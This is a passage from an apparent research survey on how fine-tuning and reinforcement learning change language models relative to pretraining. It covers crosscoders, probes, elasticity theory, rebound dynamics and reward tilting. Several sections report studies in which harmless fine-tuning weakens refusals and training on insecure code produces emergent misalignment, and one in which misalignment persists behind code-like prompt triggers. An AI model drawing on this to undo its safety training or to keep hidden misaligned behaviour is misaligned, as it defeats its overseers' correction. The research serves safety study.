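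The upper bound of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3 at 16 bits per weight, so the program presumably contains a complete set of new weights. But the GSM8K training data take up only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should do roughly as well. A low upper bound of this kind shows that a task is easy, but a high one is very little evidence that the task is hard.

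These results support the hypothesis in that nearly all the information needed for a good score comes from pretraining, but they don't show that post-training can change a model only slightly. The length of a program limits how much it can specify, but not how much behaviour it changes. For example, an instruction to give the opposite of every true answer takes a few dozen characters and affects everything the model says. A few hundred bytes can also hold several facts that appear nowhere in the corpus. Post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach in mathematics from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, so it did more than make the old best score easier to reach. Some of this gain may be specific to the test, because the developers had included the GSM8K training data in post-training.

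### Features before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can compare the activations of a base model with those of its post-trained version to look for where in the network a change happens, which a short program doesn't show. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on base models and used them to rebuild the activations of the chat versions. Their results are part of the evidence for the earlier observation that such tools usually still work after post-training.

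Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 16 of the chat version of Mistral 7B with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, then measured the loss on ordinary text. An autoencoder trained on the base model gave nearly the same loss as one trained on the chat model. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. A small Qwen model gave similar results, but the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually far in post-training, did not. The autoencoders also failed on a small share of tokens (under 1 per cent), mostly the special marker at the start of a text, and most tests excluded these tokens.

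A low loss can still hide a few new features that rarely matter on ordinary text. A crosscoder is designed to find them. It reads the activations of both models at once and learns one list of features, each with its own direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

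Here $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is on the current text, and it is the same for both models. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that seem to exist only in the chat model are errors of the method. Standard crosscoder training penalizes long directions, so it may shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when the feature is weakly present there. It may also represent a concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard method classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues rescaled each one to fit the base model's activations as well as possible and found that many were present there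 too.

A crosscoder without that penalty mostly avoided these errors and found more features that really were specific to chat. Several concern refusals, and others respond to false information, to personal questions about the model, or to the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. So fine-tuning seems to create some new features, mostly about being an assistant. Minder and colleagues still think the general claim that fine-tuning repurposes old abilities is unproven.

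Studies of particular mechanisms also tend to find that they already exist in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks at attention heads that make a model agree with a wrong answer in the prompt. Seven of the ten strongest heads in the early group were the same before and after post-training, as were nine of the ten strongest in the late group. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a normalised scale. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar pattern in apparent self-repair, where other parts of a network seem to compensate after researchers disable a neuron. Base models already show this effect, and instruction tuning strengthens it in Qwen and Mistral.

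Some evidence points the other way. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changes how models process repeated information, and cites earlier work in which instruction tuning rotated internal representations towards the tasks users set. Doubling the strength of an existing mechanism can also matter as much to a user as adding a new one. For example, a base model that would have rejected a false claim may accept it after fine-tuning, even though every attention head involved was already there.

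### What a model represents and what it answers

A base model and its post-trained version may contain the same features but use them differently in their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested this in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and in their post-trained versions. It compared each model's answers with the classifications of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. If the probe can tell true statements from false ones, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, whether or not the model uses it.

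Laubrock evaluated probes and answers with a signed version of $d'$, the measure of separation that Braun used for steering vectors. A $d'$ of 0 is chance. At 1, a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher "true" score than a randomly chosen false one 76 per cent of the time. A negative value means that false statements tend to get the higher "true" scores. The clearest results came from 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", for which the highest measurable $d'$ is 4.54.

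| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Every base model represented the truth of these statements almost perfectly, but four answered badly. Post-training largely or completely fixed their answers. The other two already answered well, and post-training made one of them, OLMo 3, slightly worse. The Gemma results are less certain because those base models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about a fifth.

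Laubrock also trained probes on ordinary statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes got the negated statements backwards. They seem to have detected whether a city and a country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same signal, but Laubrock didn't test this for individual statements.

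Post-training made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Probes separated the two kinds well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the short chats and more for the longer texts. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of these answers by 0.34 on average, but the effect varied a lot. OLMo 2 improved on the chats, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings of the question. In most conditions the models gave nearly every text the same answer, so these scores describe small differences in probability more than verdicts.

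### Where the change happens

Laubrock tested whether fine-tuning changes only the upper layers of the network, which handle the last steps before an answer, by building hybrids with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. This works because both versions started from the same weights. The base version of Apertus could somewhat tell human from AI textbook summaries ($d'$ = 0.43). Replacing its first 8 of 32 layers with those from the fine-tuned version lowered its score to −0.50. The reverse hybrid, with the first 8 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned version, scored 0.59. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. The repair of negation depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

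The early layers therefore matter, but the hybrids don't isolate their effect. The first Apertus hybrid did much worse than the fully fine-tuned model, which scored −0.04, so part of the hybrid's failure comes from combining layers that had not been trained together.

Laubrock then left the layers in place and swapped activations between the two versions of each model at selected points in the prompt. From the middle of the network upwards, swapping activations on the text had almost no effect on judgements of authorship, while swapping those on the words after it, where the prompt asks for a verdict, transferred the change from one version to the other. Below the middle, swapping activations on the text transferred part of the change in Apertus and none in OLMo 2. For negation, OLMo 2's representation of the statement had changed most. At layer 12, using the fine-tuned activations on the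 statement alone gave its base model 82 per cent of the repair. In the other three models tested, the maximum ranged from 19 to 45 per cent.

The title's distinction holds only partly. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the models used information from their training text, but in some cases it also changed how they represented that information.

A small amount of training can change a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in one condition added 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI writing. The added texts raised $d'$ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chats, $d'$ fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in a chat. Probes on the texts themselves worked about as well as before.

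A probe fitted to news in the original base model predicted how the fine-tuned model would rank individual chats (a rank correlation of 0.68), including its mistakes. Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answer to a signal already present in the base model. The experiment doesn't explain why official post-training made these judgements worse, since the 20,000 ordinary conversations did not reproduce that decline.

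Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to evidence in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI. These figures imply odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, which differ by a factor of 16, so an ideal Bayesian reader would shift its log odds by $\ln 16$, or 2.77 nats, between the two prompts. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, though they also gave more extreme probabilities in general. The Bayesian account of prompting therefore doesn't exactly describe the models before or after post-training, and fine-tuning can make a model that underreacts to a statement overreact to it.

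### The spread of outputs

Pretraining rewards a base model for reproducing the proportions of its corpus, but fine-tuning can end this quickly. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on open-ended questions, many of them controversial. They drew five answers per question and measured how many distinct word stems two answers share, as a fraction of all the stems in either:

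$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

On the controversial questions, the average rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. On a second set of open-ended questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The chat model's answers to the controversial questions were also about eleven times as long, which may account for some of the overlap.

The base model's answers usually supported either yes or no, and different samples could disagree, while the chat model tended to present both views every time. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from "distributional" pluralism, where views vary between answers, to "Overton" pluralism, where each answer covers a range of reasonable views. Information that appeared only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. On this evidence, users lose less information from the chat model's sameness than the word counts suggest.

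Lake and colleagues then tried to get chat-style answers from the base model by prompting alone. Their prompt included example answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer they wanted. The base model's closest attempt had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, close to the average overlap of 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. They conclude that post-training captures useful behaviour the base model already has without extending it.

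The comparison favors the base model, because its 0.33 is the best of five attempts while the 0.34 is an average, and because the summary revealed much of the content. The result is therefore good evidence that the base model can write such answers, but weaker evidence that it already contained their content. The study also used small models from 2023, and its questions asked for information and opinions, not difficult reasoning. Still, it separates two meanings of "tied" quite well. Fine-tuning easily stops a model from following the frequencies in its training text, even where its answers still consist of material the base model could produce.

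### Changing outputs without changing representations

Fine-tuning can rarely change a model's outputs without changing anything inside the model. The output layer turns the final activations into logits, so if that layer stays the same, different probabilities require different activations. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that the structure of this layer is virtually identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their different answers must therefore come from changes earlier in the network. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, post-training substantially restructured the output layer too, so even identical final activations could lead to different words.

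The phrase makes more sense if "representation" means the information that the activations on a text contain, and "readout" means everything that later turns it into an answer. Suppose a model represents two things about a statement: whether the city and country belong together, $a$, and whether the statement is true, $t$. Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model answers "true" when the score

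$$s = w_a a + w_t t$$

is positive. For an ordinary statement $a$ equals $t$, so the score is $(w_t + w_a)\,t$. For a negated one $a$ is the opposite of $t$, which makes it $(w_t - w_a)\,t$. With $w_a = 2$ and $w_t = 1$, the model gets every ordinary statement right and every negated one wrong. Exchanging the two weights makes it right about both. Nothing about $a$ or $t$ has changed, and a test on ordinary statements wouldn't detect any difference, but every answer about a negated statement is now the opposite of what it was.

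Real networks are less tidy than this example, as the changes in OLMo 2's early layers show. But the example shows why similar representations are poor evidence that fine-tuning is weak. A model can keep nearly all the features it learned in pretraining and still give opposite answers to a whole class of questions. The information behind the old answers can also survive fine-tuning, and further training may be able to reconnect it to the output.

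## Why further training can undo fine-tuned behaviour

Further training can remove behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning, even when nobody intends it to. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless examples alone can substantially disrupt a model's refusals. One explanation is that models have a lasting tendency to return to their pretraining text, which would support the argument for a permanent limit on steering. Another is that anything a network learned recently from a small dataset is easy to undo, regardless of what it learned before.

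### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. They describe resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution during fine-tuning, and rebound, in which a model that fine-tuning has moved further away returns faster when training is reversed.

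Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a compressor of all the text it has trained on. Text that the model considers more probable takes fewer bits to store, so the model with the lowest loss is the best compressor. They represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts and assume that a model can learn only the upper levels. They then average each branch's frequency across the datasets, weighted by dataset size, so the largest dataset has the most influence.

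The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (the pretraining text), a smaller one $D_2$ (the fine-tuning text) and a very small new one $D_3$ that disturbs the model. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other as $k$ grows. A small disturbance therefore changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning text roughly $k$ times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

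Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force $F$ acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset corresponds to the stretch:

$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With ten trillion pretraining tokens and one billion fine-tuning tokens, $k$ is 10,000. If the constant were 1, a disturbance that changed the fit to the pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token would change the fit to the fine-tuning text by 1 bit per token. This example only illustrates the formula, and nobody has measured such an effect.

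The ratio also leaves out how large the changes are. In the proof, the change for the fine-tuning text shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ and the change for the pretraining text in proportion to $1/k^2$. With $k$ at 10,000 and a new dataset a tenth the size of the fine-tuning set, the fit to the fine-tuning text changes by about 0.00001, times a constant. Such a small change couldn't reverse any behaviour, so even if the theorem is right about the ratio, it doesn't explain why fine-tuned behaviour is fragile.

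### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy of each after each third of the data. They collected answers from every copy, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied. In one comparison, for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. In another, on questions about truthfulness, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

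Even the larger gaps are hard to interpret. The loss includes the entropy of the answers, so backward training would also have a lower loss if the earlier versions gave more predictable answers. Also, only the later versions had already been in the state they were being trained towards. Backward training may be easier because it returns a model to an earlier state, which need not be the pretrained one.

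To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They ran a similar test with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster when they were trained on the opposite kind. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as resistance to further change near the pretrained distribution.

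The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had trained on more text (0.1 to 3 trillion tokens). A 72-billion-weight Qwen model also rebounded on the film reviews, so the effect isn't limited to small models, but the evidence for the two trends comes from models with at most 7 billion weights.

The trend with pretraining volume has another possible explanation. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more this noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In the spring analogy, more pretraining data should make the pretraining spring stiffer, but in these experiments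 longer pretraining made what the models had learned easier to disturb. A steeper fall in TinyLlama may therefore occur only because the same further training changes a longer-trained model more, in any direction.

### Compression without order

Ji and colleagues name their assumption about the data as the main theoretical limitation. They assume that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. But the ratio in the theorem doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the model compresses the pretraining and fine-tuning text together as well as possible. Its total loss, $kL_1 + L_2$ in units of the smaller dataset's size, is then at a minimum, so a tiny disturbance leaves the total unchanged:

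$$k\,\frac{dL_1}{dl} + \frac{dL_2}{dl} = 0.$$

The loss on the smaller dataset therefore changes exactly $k$ times as much, but in the opposite direction. In the 2024 version of the theorem, both losses change in the same direction, because the proof drops a term as large as the result. A revised version appeared in 2025. If the new text contradicts the fine-tuning examples, the loss on those examples rises and the loss on the pretraining text falls very slightly, which is the kind of reversal the theory is meant to explain. If the new text is statistically independent of both datasets, as the theorem assumes, the loss on the fine-tuning examples falls slightly.

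A more serious problem is that joint compression ignores the order of the training text. Suppose half of the film reviews in the pretraining text are positive, and someone fine-tunes the model on positive reviews only, with $k$ at 10,000. If the model compressed all this text together, 50.005 per cent of the reviews it wrote would be positive. Fine-tuning would have had almost no effect, so there would be almost nothing to undo. Real fine-tuning changes a model a great deal because the model trains on the fine-tuning text last.

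Other research confirms that the order of training data matters. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that models remember the last batches of pretraining best. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compared a checkpoint of the open model Pythia with a version trained for another 70,000 steps, and still detected the order of the earlier training data in the later version. According to *Fresh in memory* (2025), models' activations encode when they learned something, in a form that a linear probe can read. If recent text has extra influence, new training can displace fine-tuned behaviour for the same reason that fine-tuning displaced pretrained behaviour.

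Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide better support for elasticity in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless examples at a time, chosen from a set of 15,000. Some runs used the examples with the largest gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the weights, and others used examples with medium gradients. The large-gradient examples left Qwen2.5-7B closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for medium gradients) and further from the original assistant (0.25, compared with 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

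This is consistent with a drift towards the pretrained model, but the new examples could also have caused it. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients often had very short answers, whereas the assistants usually gave long ones. If the pretrained models also tended to give short answers, then learning to be brief would have made the assistants more like them even if the pretraining text had no influence. In the last layer, the gradients of these examples did point slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers showed no such effect.

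### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the individual training step rather than dataset sizes. They define the alignment score $S$ as the probability that the model produces an output from a chosen class of wanted outputs, such as safe answers, and calculate how one step of fine-tuning changes $S$.

The result is simplest for one-word answers with an "identity kernel". A kernel describes how much training on one output changes the logits of others, and with the identity kernel each word's logit responds only to the error on that word. Write $a$ for the model's distribution over words when its answer is wanted, $b$ for its distribution when the answer is unwanted, $p$ for the distribution in the new training data and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then

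$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(a-b)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force depends on the new data. It raises the score if the data resemble the model's wanted answers more than its unwanted ones, and lowers it if they resemble the unwanted ones more. The rebound force depends only on the model's current outputs. The sums of squares measure how narrow each distribution is. A sum is 1 when only one word is possible and 0.1 when ten words are equally likely.

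Suppose the model gives a wanted answer 90 per cent of the time, always the same one, while its unwanted answers have ten equally likely forms. The rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.1\times 0.1$, or −0.89. If the wanted answers also have ten equally likely forms, the force is only −0.08, so behaviour should be easier to reverse if the model learned it from narrow data. If both kinds of answer have ten forms but the model gives wanted answers only 10 per cent of the time, the force is +0.08 and pushes the score up, so strongly misaligned models should rebound too.

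Huang and colleagues tested how the variety of safety training data affects later training. They trained models on four sets of safe answers to the same prompts, ranging from one fixed refusal to varied answers in ten styles. The models started with the same safety score, but those trained on narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster in later training. This happened even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, which should push models only weakly away from safe behaviour.

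They also trained three base models with 2 to 8 billion weights on bad advice until the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they then trained the models on good advice, the rate of harmful answers fell steeply within a few steps. Ji and colleagues had seen a similar rebound in models trained on film reviews, including when the negative training came first.

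*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct answers can suppress this misalignment, even when they come from a different subject. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples and seemed to stay safe when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The same check would be useful on other datasets used to study recovery.

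"Force" is also a slightly misleading name, because the rebound force acts only during training. It is the part of each training step that lowers the probability of what the model already produces. If the new data have exactly the same distribution as the model's current outputs, the driving and rebound forces cancel, and the score doesn't change on average.

This formula does not include the pretraining distribution. If wanted and unwanted answers are equally narrow, the rebound force pushes $S$ towards 50 per cent, whatever the score was after pretraining. In a real network, pretraining shapes the kernel and the two answer distributions, so it can affect the rebound indirectly. But the formula shows that a model can rebound without being specially tied to its original text.

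The full theory adds up these effects over every token. It assumes that the kernel stays roughly stable, which is plausible for short fine-tuning but not for pretraining. The forces are too complex to measure in a large model, so Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as direct measurements of the forces.

### The trace of earlier training

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage. They first trained a model towards a behaviour for 128 to 1,024 steps, then reversed the training until the score returned to its original level, and finally repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage was, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. They call this effect rehearsal priming and found it for safety, misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

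At the start of the third stage, the models had almost the same score, although their first stages had differed in length. Huang and colleagues required each score to be within 0.005 of the original for safety and sentiment, and within 0.03 for misalignment. If reverse training had simply returned each model to its pretrained distribution, the length of the first stage should no longer have mattered. A pull towards that distribution may still exist, but it can't explain on its own why the models relearned at different speeds.

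One possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a model can return to the same $S$ while keeping a different $a$. For example, two models might both refuse a request 10 per cent of the time and each have ten equally likely other answers. The first model has ten equally likely ways to refuse. The second learned a particular refusal earlier and still uses it for 80 per cent of its refusals. If new training data contain only that refusal, the bracket in the formula is 0.18 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. The second model therefore starts to relearn about 4.6 times as fast, although counting refusals would not distinguish the two.

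Huang and colleagues looked for this trace by measuring the probability that Gemma 2 2B gave to the first-stage training text after the score had returned to its original level. The table shows the average log probability per token, in nats, for one of three runs.

| Steps in first stage | Safe answers | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −1.376 | −3.000 |
| 128 | −1.152 | −2.893 |
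| 1,024 | −1.041 | −2.874 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training, and reverse training that fully reversed the score, each token of the safe answers was still about 40 per cent more probable on average than in the original model. Part of this difference may come from the reverse training, since negative film reviews also teach a model how film reviews are written. The difference grew when the initial training was extended from 128 to 1,024 steps, which is better evidence that this training left a trace, but the growth was small for the reviews, and the misalignment results were noisier.

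A trace of earlier fine-tuning can also affect behaviour directly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. After this, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers were still common on two of the eight test questions.

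### Reversal without a pull towards the text

Psychologists have long measured memory by "savings", which *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines as faster relearning after apparent forgetting. Networks that don't work with text also show savings. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models whose training switched from one language to another. When training returned to the lost language, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found that image networks needed less retraining each time they returned to an old task. So neural networks in general appear to keep a trace of earlier training that speeds relearning.

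Studies with artificial data help explain why old behaviour is so easy to recover. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an invented grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing text that used the other rules, and did not start again while this training continued. But they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

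That later loss came from random changes to the weights that accumulated during training. Adding an explicit pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. This is hard to reconcile with a strong built-in pull of the same kind, which should have protected the ability by itself. Ordinary training eventually moved these models further from what they had learned in pretraining.

Even the spontaneous recovery of old knowledge need not depend on dataset size. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with those of B. The model soon failed to recall A. It then partly regained that knowledge, although A never reappeared in the training data, before slowly and permanently forgetting it.

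At first, training shifted all the model's representations in a common direction that favoured the new answers, which hid the answers in A without erasing them. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift began to interfere with them, so training reduced it. Palit and colleagues could remove the collapse in the trained model by subtracting this shift. The pattern also depended on what the new data contained. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, performance declined slowly instead of collapsing and recovering.

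Later training can also make models forget their pretraining text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that this happens during fine-tuning, most of all when the new data are very different from the pretraining data. A cleaner test of how strongly models are tied to their pretraining text would be to pretrain some on deliberately altered text and compare the behaviour models return to when their fine-tuning is undone.

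Most evidence so far suggests that fragility is a general property of fine-tuned networks. Recent training strongly influences outputs but leaves much of the older learning in place, and the next round of training can change the outputs again. Pretraining probably matters more for what replaces a behaviour than for how easily the behaviour disappears. For example, if the new data train a model to stop refusing but don't specify what it should write instead, its answers will come largely from what it learned before.

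## Steering by reward, and whether it reaches beyond the text

Fine-tuning on examples gives a model text to imitate, which can come from any source. A reward only scores text the model has already written, so developers can't use it to introduce sentences from outside. The argument for a permanent limit therefore looks strongest for training by reward. Whether the limit matters depends on how rare an output can be and still appear among the model's samples.

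### Picking and discarding outputs

The simplest way to use a score leaves the weights alone. In best-of-$n$ sampling, software draws $n$ outputs for the same prompt, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If no two outputs have the same score, an output that beats a fraction $u$ of the alternatives becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable. With 16 draws, the best possible output becomes 16 times as probable and a middling one about 2,000 times less probable. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the original model:

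$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the original model's is at most 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. No output can become more than $n$ times as probable, so best-of-16 sampling raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most 16 in a million.

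Developers can also discard every output that fails a test and sample again. If a fraction $a$ of outputs pass, each passing output becomes $1/a$ times as probable, and the probability of each failing one falls to zero. In one sense this removes learned content, which step 4 of the argument rules out, although the content stays in the weights. The filter also lets through any harmful output that the test misses. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and the test catches 99 per cent of these, about one in 100,000 will still be harmful.

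### The optimum of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning builds this kind of selection into the weights. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Write $p$ for the starting model's distribution over outputs, $\pi$ for the new one, $r(y)$ for the score of output $y$, and $\beta$ for the price of each nat of KL divergence. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

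To find the maximum, multiply each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

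The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This is the "tilt" that Shalizi allowed for in his footnote.

The formula supports the argument for a limit only for outputs with a starting probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never assign. Those outputs stay at zero whatever the reward, because zero times anything is zero. They mostly come from rounding and from the software that draws the tokens, which often excludes the least probable ones at each step.

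Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million. It scores 1 and everything else scores 0. To raise it to one in two, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ has to be about a million, which means a $\beta$ of about 0.072. The KL divergence of the result is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 6.2 \text{ nats}.$$

Spread over a 500-token answer, this is about 0.012 nats per token, a small change for ordinary fine-tuning. Finding the answer is harder, because an even chance of seeing it once takes about $\ln 2/10^{-6}$, or 693,000, draws. A training run that draws eight answers each time it reaches a problem would have to reach that problem almost 87,000 times. The answer can still be found with enough draws, but at a probability of $10^{-30}$ the number needed would make finding it practically impossible.

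The number of attempts needed also depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole solution right about once in a million attempts, so if only the final answer is rewarded, the model will almost never receive a reward. If a grader could check each step before the next one began, the model would need about 40 attempts at individual steps. Training on easier problems first can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum takes models beyond their base versions.

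### What a training run can reach

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the destination but not the route. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives what one training step does to the probability of an output. Leaving out noise and some correction factors, the change is

$$\Delta\pi(y) \approx \eta\,\pi(y)\sum_j \pi(y_j)\,K(y,y_j)\,A(y_j).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A(y_j)$ is how far above average the output $y_j$ scored. The kernel $K$, as in Huang and colleagues' theory of rebound, measures how much training on $y_j$ affects $y$.

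The factor $\pi(y)$ means that common outputs gain most. If the rest of the expression is 0.01, an output with probability 0.1 gains 0.001, while one with probability 0.000001 gains 0.00000001. The research group Geodesic describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer" in its work on toy models of reinforcement learning.

Because the sum runs over everything the model might write, an output that never appeared in training can still become more likely if related outputs appeared and scored well. A model that earns rewards for checking its arithmetic on easy problems may start checking it on hard ones, where it had never produced a right answer. The figure of 693,000 draws in the example therefore applies to finding an answer by luck alone, and a model that generalises may need far fewer.

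Generalisation still has to start from something the model tried. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because fine-tuning on a text can raise its probability even if the model would never have written it.

### Does training on checkable problems add ability?

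Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check each answer, for instance against a known solution or a set of software tests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more reliably.

They compared models before and after this training with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

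$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

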